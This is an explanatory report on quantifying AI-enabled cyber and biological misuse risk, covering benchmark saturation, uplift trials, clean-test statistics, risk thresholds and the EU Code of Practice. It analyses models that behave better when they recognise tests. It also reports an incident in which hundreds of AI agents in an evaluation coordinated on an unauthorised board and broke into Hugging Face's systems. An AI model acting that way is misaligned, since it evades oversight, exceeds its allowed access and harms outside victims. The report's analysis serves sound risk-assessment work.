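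The number of groups depends partly on who can get such a model. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which matches the unrestricted access assumed in SaferAI's risk models but not the access a criminal would have through a public service. Groups can also get models with downloadable weights. In 2025, AISI found that these lagged 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in its internal cyber tests, and its later measurements showed a narrower gap. An analyst can use the lag to estimate when more groups will get an ability, though AISI cautions that open models may not make the same jumps in ability that frontier models recently made.

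### What happens when models reach the top of the scale

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In Murray and colleagues' cyber study, Cybench and BountyBench count as saturated when a system can reliably do every task in both, which no system could in October 2025.

Models have since reached the maximum score on several tests of the same kind. AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks includes six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same after AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process. Cybench's hacking-competition tasks are much like these, so current models probably score at or near its maximum. The inference is weaker for BountyBench, because the 2025 score was much lower and the tasks involve flaws in real software.

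Once an AI system gets a perfect score on the test, SaferAI's procedure returns the same estimate for that system and every stronger one. In the invented ransomware example, suppose the experts estimate a 12.6% chance of success for a system with a perfect score. If a later system raises the true chance to 20%, it gets the same score, so the causal model still gives about $43 million of harm a year instead of the correct figure of about $69 million. The estimate is then a lower bound, provided that greater ability brings greater harm.

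The lower bound is itself uncertain. Murray and colleagues found that the experts' estimates of uplift varied more as the benchmark task got harder. When a model saturates the test, the analyst has to rely on the estimates for the hardest tasks, where the experts disagree most.

An evaluator can keep a test useful for longer by handicapping the model. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in its narrow suite because success rates without that limit are too high to calculate a trend. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. The capped score is suitable for comparing models from year to year, but it underestimates the probability of success for any attacker willing to pay for more tokens.

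The longer-term remedy is a harder test, but that takes time to build, and models may soon solve it too. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. SaferAI would also need new expert estimates for any new test, because its experts answered questions about specific tasks in the old ones. AISI's mistaken forecast suggests that those estimates could also be wrong. AISI's specialists had designed the test themselves and were predicting less than a year ahead, whereas SaferAI's experts have to predict what criminals will achieve with systems that don't exist yet.

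### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial comes closer to measuring uplift than a benchmark does, because it compares people who have AI help with similar people who don't. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people at several skill levels attempted cybersecurity challenges, including three complete attack chains. Half could use AI tools, with models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

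Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced them. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

The trial was small for this purpose. If all 157 participants had attempted one task and about half had succeeded, the difference between the two groups would have had a margin of error of about 16 points. For novices alone the margin would be wider, so the 18-point gap could reflect a large effect or a very small one. On the harder chains, where nearly everyone failed, the trial had little chance of detecting a modest benefit.

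Its results bear on three quantities in the causal model. Completion rates help estimate how likely attackers with little skill are to succeed. Speed helps estimate the number of attempts, and novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this difference was also not statistically significant. Aguirre and colleagues also found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, perhaps by giving them basic skills or the motivation to carry on. If real beginners respond the same way, the number of attackers could grow. But the participants were in a study and didn't risk prison, so the trial can't show how many people would turn to crime.

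Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer them. The trial therefore measured the AI models together with their safeguards. SaferAI's cyber risk models assume that safeguards have failed, so an analyst who used the trial's result in them without adjustment would underestimate uplift. The result is better suited to estimating uplift for a criminal using an ordinary chat account.

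In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. About four people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6%).

### How a null result enters a scenario

In the biology trial, the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 5.2/6.6, or about 0.79, but there were so few successes that the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8. That range includes both an AI system that hinders novices and one that more than doubles their chances of success. Such a trial doesn't prove zero uplift, so it would be a mistake to set the ratio to 1.

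An analyst can combine the trial with the experts' earlier estimate and give more weight to whichever is more precise. The calculation uses logarithms, because the quantities are ratios:

log r = (w₁ log r₁ + w₂ log r₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Here r₁ is the experts' ratio, r₂ is the trial's, and each weight *w* is 1 divided by the square of that estimate's standard error on the log scale. Suppose the experts' best guess was that AI multiplies success by 1.5, and they were 95% sure the multiplier was between 0.7 and 3.3. Their estimate gets a weight of about 6.3 and the trial's gets about 2.4, which gives a combined ratio of about 1.26. The null result therefore lowers the expected increase in success from 50% to 26%. A larger trial with the same result would lower it further.

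This calculation assumes that both estimates concern the same AI system, but trials go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, models a year newer than those in a trial can complete tasks about six times as long.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers gave the challenges from their own trial to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model act as an agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and stepped in mainly when a process hung.

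The re-test had no comparison group, so it doesn't update the trial's estimate of uplift, but it does change the scenario. In the trial, the novice carried out the attack with advice from a chatbot. A novice with an agent only has to install the software and give it a goal, so the analyst should replace the step "a novice completes the attack with advice" with "a novice gets an agent to do it". The trial's null result still applies to people using 2025 chatbots, and the analyst should label it with that date. Engadget reported that the NCSC now advises firms to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

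Sperisen and colleagues add that their targets had no defenders, and that AI may also be helping defenders. They saw one model save time by building on what a different model had left behind in an earlier attack on the same system. If criminals' agents can do this, one break-in makes the next more likely.

### When nothing goes wrong in testing

For rare failures, an analyst may have only a clean test record. Suppose testers send a chat service *n* harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is:

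(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest failure rate that fits the record at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

The same rule gives an upper limit on the rate of unlisted disasters after a number of years without one. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Testers would need 3 million clean tests to lower the limit to one in a million. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit only to about 1.6%.

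The rule also applies to trials in which no attacker succeeds. If none of 78 people with AI help completed a difficult attack, the true success rate could still be almost 4%, which would mean nearly 400 successes if 10,000 people tried.

The limit can be wrong for reasons the formula leaves out. If testers write 30 requests and send each one ten times, they have closer to 30 independent tests than 300, and the limit is nearer to 10%. Criminals also reuse any wording that works, so the failure rate they experience may be far above the average.

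A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose it recognises a fraction *r* of tests and never fails in those, and that it fails at rate *q* otherwise. Testers will then see failures at a rate of only (1 − r)q, so a clean record gives:

q ≤ 3 / (n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 10% in ordinary use, or 100,000 failures per million uses. If it recognises every test, the clean record sets no upper limit on that rate. More tests of the same kind help only if some of them go unrecognised, and evaluators cannot determine *r*, the share recognised, from the test results. They can try to reduce it by making tests resemble real use, or look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, though that reasoning may be incomplete.

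### The break-in at Hugging Face

A test can itself cause harm. From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company discovered on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

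METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, awareness of being tested made their behaviour worse, which is the opposite of the problem in the previous calculation.

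None of SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios covers this case, because each begins with a human attacker. Mylius's STPA scenario comes closer, since the danger is an AI company's own agent, but the loss is the company's code. Shanghai AI Lab's format could also describe the incident, with the model as the threat source. These published scenarios contained several parts of the incident, but none combined a safety test, hundreds of cooperating agents and a victim outside the company. Companies' own lists are harder to check. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations don't systematically list even the ways people could misuse their systems.

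The incident is good evidence about how a causal model should be structured. It shows that a path exists from an evaluation to an outside victim, so every step on that path must have a probability above zero. It also shows that agents can act together even when a developer has tried to separate them. An analyst who had multiplied 1,200 small probabilities as if they were independent would have to redo the calculation with a common cause. For the same reason, the 700 agents that took part don't count as 700 separate failures.

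A single event provides much less information about frequency. If such events happen independently at a constant rate, observing one in a year gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate that runs from one every 40 years to about five and a half a year. The calculation also assumes that the analyst chose the year beforehand. Someone who starts counting because an attack has just made the news will tend to overestimate the rate.

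A rate per year may be the wrong measure. To predict the next break-in, an analyst needs to know how many comparable evaluations companies ran without one, how many agents took part and what access they had. One break-in among 50 evaluations implies a much higher risk per evaluation than one among 50,000. OpenAI also changed its safeguards after the break-in, so even a good estimate for July would need adjusting for later evaluations.

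One event can still be enough to choose between two very different estimates. Suppose one analyst had put the chance of such a break-in at 0.1% a year and another at 20%. The event was 200 times more likely on the second estimate than on the first, so a reader who had thought the first analyst ten times more likely to be right should now favour the second by 20 to 1. The same event would barely help the reader choose between estimates of 20% and 30%.

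Incidents involving human criminals are also hard to interpret, because an analyst needs to know what would have happened without AI. An attack that Engadget described as AI-powered disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Even if that description is right, the attackers might have caused the same disruption with older tools, in which case the damage belongs in the baseline. The total harm from crimes in which someone used AI can therefore be much larger than the harm that AI added. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security teams build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. To help estimate uplift, the database would also have to include failed attacks and similar attacks without AI, which are hard to collect because criminals rarely report them.

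## How much risk is acceptable

In the invented ransomware example, small firms lose about $43 million a year if criminals have the AI system and $12 million if they don't. Before the company can use this estimate to decide whether to release the system, someone has to set a limit on acceptable risk, called a risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how regulators and companies could do this.

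### What a threshold has to specify

"No more than $20 million" is too vague to serve as a threshold, because two analysts could apply it to the same estimate and disagree. A complete version might require at least 90% confidence that the system will add no more than $20 million a year to what firms with fewer than 50 employees in one country lose to extortion, compared with a world in which criminals have no useful AI. In symbols:

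P(H₁ − H₀ ≤ L) ≥ c

H₁ is the average yearly harm with the AI system, H₀ is the average yearly harm in the baseline, L is the limit and c is the confidence required.

Koessler and colleagues think setting risk limits over a 12-month period might suit the way companies plan. But a terrorist group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so a 12-month limit would miss a later attack that a model released today makes possible.

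The population at risk is harder to define for AI than for a power station. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and the risk to society within 50 miles. An AI service can contribute to harm anywhere in the world, so its risk limit may need to cover people everywhere. For example, a limit on ransomware harm in one country would leave out the same attackers' victims abroad.

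A threshold also needs a rule for how directly AI must cause a harm for it to count. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting direct effects, such as harm to users or harm by criminals, and leaving out indirect ones, such as the losses of workers whom AI replaces. They admit that the distinction can be blurry.

Whether a system's risk is acceptable can depend on how much confidence the evaluator requires. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, describe two tests, one comparing the limit with the average estimate and the other comparing it with the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval. Suppose the limit on total losses is $50 million, the average estimate is $43 million, and the interval runs from $15 million to $95 million. The system passes the first test but fails the second.

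The stricter test gives a company a reason to collect better evidence, since a narrower interval may allow the system to pass. It can also block a fairly safe system that few people have studied. Raman and colleagues recommend more testing, with a larger sample, when the interval includes the limit.

### One estimate under three rules

Suppose three regulators accept the same estimate for the ransomware example but apply different limits.

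| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Total losses may not exceed $50 million a year | $43 million | Accept |
| The system may add no more than $20 million to losses without AI | $43 million − $12 million = $31 million | Reject |
| The system may add no more than 30% to losses with the previous model, already at $36 million | $43 million ÷ $36 million = 1.19, a rise of 19% | Accept |

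The cap on total losses counts everything the victims lose, but it makes the decision depend on crime unrelated to AI. A system that added $2 million in losses would fail if losses without AI were $49 million, while a system that added $45 million would pass if they were $1 million.

The second rule limits marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this rule where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cybercrime. They suggest limiting total risk where AI creates a new danger, such as an AI system escaping human control. They also want marginal risk measured in absolute units, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

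The third rule has a more serious flaw. Suppose a company releases five models in turn, and each raises losses 25% above the level with the model before it. Starting from $12 million, losses rise to $15 million, $18.8 million, $23.4 million, $29.3 million and finally $36.6 million. Every model passes the 30% limit, but losses have tripled:

1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05

A dollar limit wouldn't solve this if the baseline kept moving. Every model would pass a $20 million limit, because the largest single step is about $7.3 million. If the baseline were fixed at the $12 million lost without AI, the fifth model would fail, because losses would be $24.6 million above that.

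In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that most of the company safety policies they reviewed, largely from 2025, compare new models with AI that is already available. Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. They are especially worried about models with downloadable weights, since a company can't withdraw one after discovering that the last comparison was too lenient.

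A reasonable argument for doing so is that holding back a model prevents almost no crime if criminals can already use an equally good one. But suppose five companies offer equally useful models and the ransomware group needs only one. If any single company withdrew its model, losses would stay at $43 million. Each company could truthfully say that its own model added nothing, although the five together added $31 million.

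Koessler and colleagues also warn that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Comparing a model with its rivals is useful for finding out what one company's restraint would achieve. But a regulator deciding how much AI-assisted crime society should tolerate needs a baseline that doesn't rise with every model release.

### Adding up scenarios

A system whose total risk is too high can also pass if analysts compare each scenario with the limit separately. Suppose the limit is $20 million a year in expected harm, and ten scenarios each add $5 million. Each scenario is below the limit, but together they add $50 million. A company could even get a failing scenario through by splitting it into smaller ones.

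Expected harm can be added up even when scenarios share causes, as long as analysts don't count the same loss twice. Probabilities need more care. If ten disasters are independent and each has a 0.5% chance of happening in a year, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If ten scenarios each have a 0.5% chance of happening, each one meets a 1% limit. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one will happen is about 4.9%, almost five times the limit. If instead a single cause triggers all ten, the chance of at least one is 0.5%, but all the harm occurs at once.

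American rocket launch regulators used to set a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Koessler and colleagues note that this left the overall limit almost unchanged, since three times 30 is 90. They conclude that a threshold should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios.

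*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, points out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together, whereas most discussion is about one company at a time. If a regulator allowed each of ten companies to add $20 million, the total could reach $200 million. It might also be much lower, because criminals who already use one company's model may gain little from a second. Adding up the companies' own estimates could therefore exaggerate the total, so someone would have to model the companies together.

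Once there is an overall limit, a company has to decide where to reduce the risk. Caputo and colleagues describe a "risk budget", under which the company may choose any combination of safeguards that brings the total risk below the limit. If one safeguard prevents $10 million of harm for $500,000 and another prevents $1 million for the same price, the company can buy the first. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost and risk.

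### Why use risk thresholds at all?

Koessler and colleagues mainly argue that risk thresholds concern the harm itself. A capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless, or be much stricter about one danger than another. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm.

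A threshold also links an estimate to a decision. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide afterwards that the estimated risk is acceptable, which is harder if it has already set its limit. In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses any risks. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit on harm leaves companies free to invent better safeguards, whereas a rule that requires today's safeguards may soon be out of date.

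Their main doubt is whether anyone can estimate the risk well enough. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between AI companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and about weaknesses in society's defences.

A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the ransomware example, the estimated success rates of the three steps are 42%, 50% and 60%. If the company's analysts chose 37%, 45% and 54%, the added harm would fall from $31 million to about $19 million, below the $20 million limit. Nobody could prove the lower figures wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own, and that companies bring in outside assessors. Different assessors could also estimate different steps, making it harder for any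 one of them to aim for a particular total.

Because of these doubts, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company first chooses a limit on harm, then uses a causal model to find the capability level at which the estimated harm would reach it.

Suppose the ransomware limit is $20 million above the $12 million baseline, so total losses may reach $32 million. With AI, there are 130 groups that each make 12 attempts, and a successful attempt costs a firm $220,000. If these figures stay the same, the highest acceptable success rate *p* is:

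p = $32 million / (130 × 12 × $220,000) ≈ 9.3%

Experts can then estimate how well a model would have to score on a cyber test to raise the success rate to 9.3%. That score becomes the capability threshold. When the company trains a new model, it can run the test without repeating the full risk estimate. The original estimate may be wrong, but the experts make it before the company has a particular release to decide on, and outsiders have time to challenge it.

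Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should for now "inform, but not determine" these decisions. A company might leave a capability threshold where it is, even if the estimates suggest it allows too much risk, because the capability brings large benefits or because the company distrusts the estimates. This is sensible when estimates are poor, but it leaves companies with much of the discretion that the risk threshold was supposed to limit. Koessler and colleagues offer a middle course in which a company that exceeds the risk threshold must either carry out further tests or notify its board or a regulator, which may have the power to veto the release.

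### Proposals for AI

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk, ranging from weapons to mass unemployment. Most of the thresholds are qualitative. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they consider the risk intolerable when a model is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and scientific papers for planning or carrying out an attack. For deception, they consider it intolerable when a model can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety.

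They define "substantial" only as greater than detectable. They don't want to treat every detectable increase as intolerable, because that would discourage companies from running sensitive tests. They also provide templates with blank percentages, such as a y% acceleration in AI research that makes loss of control z% more likely, and leave others to fill them in.

Raman and colleagues deliberately set their limits early, calling for action when the increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes "severe". For models with downloadable weights, they suggest a limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They would also set some thresholds without counting a model's safeguards, since users can often get around them. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that people can use before better estimates exist. However, two evaluators may disagree about what counts as substantial,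 which is the problem a numerical limit is meant to solve.

Caputo and colleagues prefer numbers where the evidence allows them. They would sort AI systems into tiers, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and decide in advance which safeguards each tier requires. In their example, minor harm might be acceptable at a probability of 85% but not at 95%, and serious harm at 1% but not at 5%. These percentages lack a time period and an exact definition of harm, but they illustrate the principle that the acceptable probability should fall as the harm grows.

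The memo also recommends safety buffers, which should be wider where measurements are less reliable and where the possible harm is greater. With a 30% buffer, an evaluator would treat the ransomware estimate of $43 million as $56 million, which would put the system over the $50 million cap. For risks that nobody can quantify, Caputo and colleagues suggest defining risk tiers with representative scenarios. The top tier would mean that a harmful scenario had fully occurred, and lower tiers would mean that parts of it had. This avoids false precision, but it works badly for a sudden disaster that happens all at once.

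In their paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for using undefined terms. Microsoft's policy refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers and Amazon's to "material uplift". A few companies have used numbers. Magic, which develops AI for programming, based its cyber threshold partly on a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break into critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's policy suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but OpenAI later dropped this measure. These figures measure how much a model helps an attacker, and none limits the probability or amount of harm.

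Jackson and colleagues' own sample threshold is met when AI changes attackers' methods so much that defences fall behind, or when it causes a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat. They concede that this wording has some of the faults they criticise. They mainly propose breaking the threshold down into variables, such as how convincing AI-written phishing messages are and how often filters catch them, and connecting these in a Bayesian network that could estimate the probability that the risk has become "intolerable". Someone would still have to define "intolerable" and decide whether a 10% or a 50% probability is enough to stop a release. Jackson and colleagues call this a societal challenge rather than a statistical one.

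### What the law calls catastrophic

Some companies and lawmakers have set numerical thresholds for severity. According to Jackson and colleagues, xAI's 2025 policy classified an attack with weapons of mass destruction, or a cyberterrorist attack on critical infrastructure, as catastrophic if it caused more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100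 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The legislature later amended the act.

These definitions establish how severe an event must be, but not what probability of it is acceptable. The words "material" and "unreasonable" exclude remote possibilities but don't specify whether an annual chance of one in 100, or one in a million, is too high. Jackson and colleagues interpret SB 53 as requiring developers to set their own measurable thresholds, so two companies could follow the same law and accept very different risks.

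A definition based on single incidents also leaves out harm that builds up from many small ones. In the ransomware example, about 200 firms lose an average of $220,000 each. Even if the total were 50 times as high, at more than $2 billion a year, no single extortion would come close to California's $1 billion threshold.

### Limits in other industries

Regulators in other industries have set limits on risk as probabilities. Koessler and colleagues collected limits from aviation and from British and Dutch nuclear power, and Behrens and Özcan describe the American nuclear limits in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*.

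| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | A large release of radioactive material | 1 in a million per reactor-year |
| British nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
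| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10 people | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion per year |

The two Dutch rows are points on a curve of frequency against deaths, often called an F/N curve. On such a curve, the acceptable frequency falls as the number of deaths per accident rises, and on the Dutch curve it falls a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. Accidents that kill 10 people may therefore cause at most one death every 10,000 years on average, while those that kill 1,000 may cause at most one every million years. The regulator thus treats one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. An AI regulator could use such a curve for events as different in scale as a ransomware attack on one hospital and a failure of the national power grid.

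When a risk falls between the two British limits, operators must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They have to keep adding safeguards until the cost of a further one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. In the ransomware example, a safeguard that returned attackers' success rate to 6% would prevent about $23 million of harm a year. If it cost $30 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the company might still have to buy it, because $30 million may not be grossly disproportionate to $23 million.

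ALARP can work with AI even when estimates of total risk are poor, because a regulator can ask why a company hasn't adopted a known safeguard. But it doesn't guarantee that the remaining risk is small. If no practicable safeguard existed for a very dangerous model, the risk would already be as low as reasonably practicable. The British system deals with this through its upper limit on risk, but applying that limit requires an estimate of total risk. Critics also call ALARP vague and say that it discourages innovation.

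Aviation's numerical limits are harder to transfer to AI. The flight-hour is a useful unit because more flying generally means more chances of an accident, and total flight-hours change slowly. If an AI service received a billion requests a day, a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion requests would allow a catastrophe every day. The risk of misuse also doesn't rise steadily with use, since a thousand new customers who write essays add less risk than one capable terrorist.

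A per-reactor limit has a similar weakness, but regulators can manage it because they license every plant. If 100 reactors were each exactly at the American limit, core damage would occur about once a century on average. By contrast, a company can start thousands of copies of an AI model in a day, and a flaw in one may affect them all.

Such a low failure rate is also hard to prove. By the rule for clean test records, it would take about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a billion per flight-hour. Aircraft engineers can instead combine the failure rates of parts they have tested, but this can't be done for a neural network.

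Even established industries differ widely in how much risk they accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The limits ranged from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, in Switzerland. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. An AI regulator who did the same could find a precedent for almost any limit in that range.

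### Who should set the limit

Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk and companies must show that they meet it. They found that AI companies mostly governed themselves through voluntary commitments. The laws in California and New York have since added legal duties, but their definitions of catastrophic harm don't specify what probability of such harm is acceptable.

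The argument for public limits is that AI companies profit from risks that other people bear. The owner of a dental practice may lose her files to criminals who used an AI system she has never heard of. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to decide how much of this risk she should bear. Caputo and colleagues add that competition pushes companies to cut corners, especially with their most capable and therefore riskiest systems. In a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, cited by Raman and colleagues, between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

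Companies know more about the technology than regulators do and can respond more quickly when a model gains a new ability. A regulator who doesn't understand the estimates may choose a limit that is impossible to check, or rely on the companies for advice and gradually adopt their view. Governments also disagree with one another. Raman and colleagues note that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poorer one, yet the AI company may have its headquarters in the rich country.

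These arguments support having governments set the limit on risk, companies produce the estimates, and outside experts check them. Technical knowledge helps a company estimate that a release will add $31 million in losses, but it gives the company no special authority to decide that the victims should accept those losses. Until governments set a limit, Koessler and colleagues want companies at least to define their own. They point out that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable when they choose to develop or release a model.

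### Whether benefits should count

Suppose the AI system in the ransomware example also saves small firms $200 million a year in bookkeeping costs. A regulator who looks only at the $31 million of added crime would reject a system that leaves the firms far better off as a group. Caputo and colleagues agree that risk managers should eventually consider such benefits, since blocking a safe and useful system also does harm.

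Koessler and colleagues would nevertheless concentrate on harm for now, because benefits are even harder to measure. Nobody can say how much one model will contribute to a cure for cancer, or how much economic growth would justify a given number of deaths in a terrorist attack. Maritime regulators have tried to calculate how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death. They measured benefit by company revenue and took the acceptable ratio of risk to benefit from aviation. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

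Adding up gains and losses across firms can hide unfairness, because the firms that save money on bookkeeping may not be the ones that criminals attack. A firm that closes after being extorted doesn't benefit from its competitors' savings. A regulator might therefore limit the risk to any one firm as well as the overall loss, just as many safety regulators limit the risk to individuals separately from the risk to society.

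When regulators weigh benefits against risk also matters. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should always consider benefits when they choose a limit, and can accept more risk from a more useful technology. Many safety regulators refuse to consider benefits again when a particular project exceeds the upper limit. This makes sense for AI, because a company can almost always describe large benefits from the model it is about to release. Any extortion that the system helps firms block is separate from these benefits, because the estimate of marginal risk already accounts for it.

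### Outcomes that no benefit can justify

Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and hold that no benefit could justify failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid them. They accept trade-offs for lesser risks.

The case for a flat prohibition is strongest for harm that nobody can reverse. If a company is wrong about bookkeeping software, it can withdraw the product and compensate its customers, but it can't compensate the victims of a pandemic that kills a large part of humanity. A flat prohibition is also harder to bargain away. Once a company may accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for enough economic growth, its decision depends on very uncertain estimates of both, and it has an interest in how those estimates come out.

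One objection to prohibiting an outcome is that the prohibition can't reduce its probability to zero. Almost any useful model might contribute to a disaster through some remote chain of events. If even a one-in-a-trillion chance were too much, the rule would forbid nearly everything, including AI systems that would help prevent other disasters. A regulator who wants to prohibit an outcome has to either choose a probability low enough to ignore or prohibit something easier to observe.

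Raman and colleagues take the second course. They suggest treating a model's ability to copy itself as a possible red line and setting the threshold several levels below it. A company can obey a ban on releasing any model that reaches a certain test result, even though nobody can promise that a catastrophe will never happen. Such a ban will sometimes block a model that would have done no harm. Koessler and colleagues think a wider safety margin is prudent when the possible harm is larger and harder to reverse, which means accepting more of these mistakes to prevent a pandemic than to prevent ransomware attacks.

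## How the results are used to accept or reject a system

A risk limit has no effect until someone compares an estimate with it and acts on the result. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies with the most capable AI models should do this. Independent experts drafted the three-chapter code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter went far beyond what companies were doing at the time.

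### The EU Code step by step

The chapter covers "systemic risks", the EU's legal term for large-scale risks from the abilities of the most advanced models. EU law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duties apply to the model, but a company should also consider the software and computing power that people are likely to use with it, so the assessment is partly system-level.

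Before it assesses a model, the company writes a framework that defines its risk tiers and the safeguards each tier requires. It also includes a forecast of when one of the company's models will pass the highest tier any has reached so far. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

Suppose the company in the ransomware example follows the Code. It first identifies risks (Commitment 2). Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, using evidence that includes past incidents and near misses. For each risk it must then "develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios". Their number and level of detail must also be appropriate, but the measure sets no minimum. The company could include the extortion of small firms as one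 of several cyber scenarios, or leave it out and write only about attacks on power stations.

Next, the company analyses each risk (Commitment 3). It gathers information that doesn't depend on the AI model, such as incident data and interviews with experts, and it tests the model. It then has to build a risk model based on its scenarios, using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", and "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimate may be a probability distribution, a cell in a risk matrix or a single word such as "moderate". A company could report that the ransomware group and others like it will take about $43 million a year from small firms, or just "probability: likely, impact: low", a rating that would probably be the same without the AI system.

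The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable (Commitment 4) by comparing the model with the tiers in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company may also include risk estimates in the tiers. The Code therefore requires the company to estimate probability and severity in the previous step, but lets it define the tiers without using that estimate. The company must still take the estimate into account when it decides, but a test score can largely determine the decision if a tier begins where a model completes half of its attempts on a simulated network.

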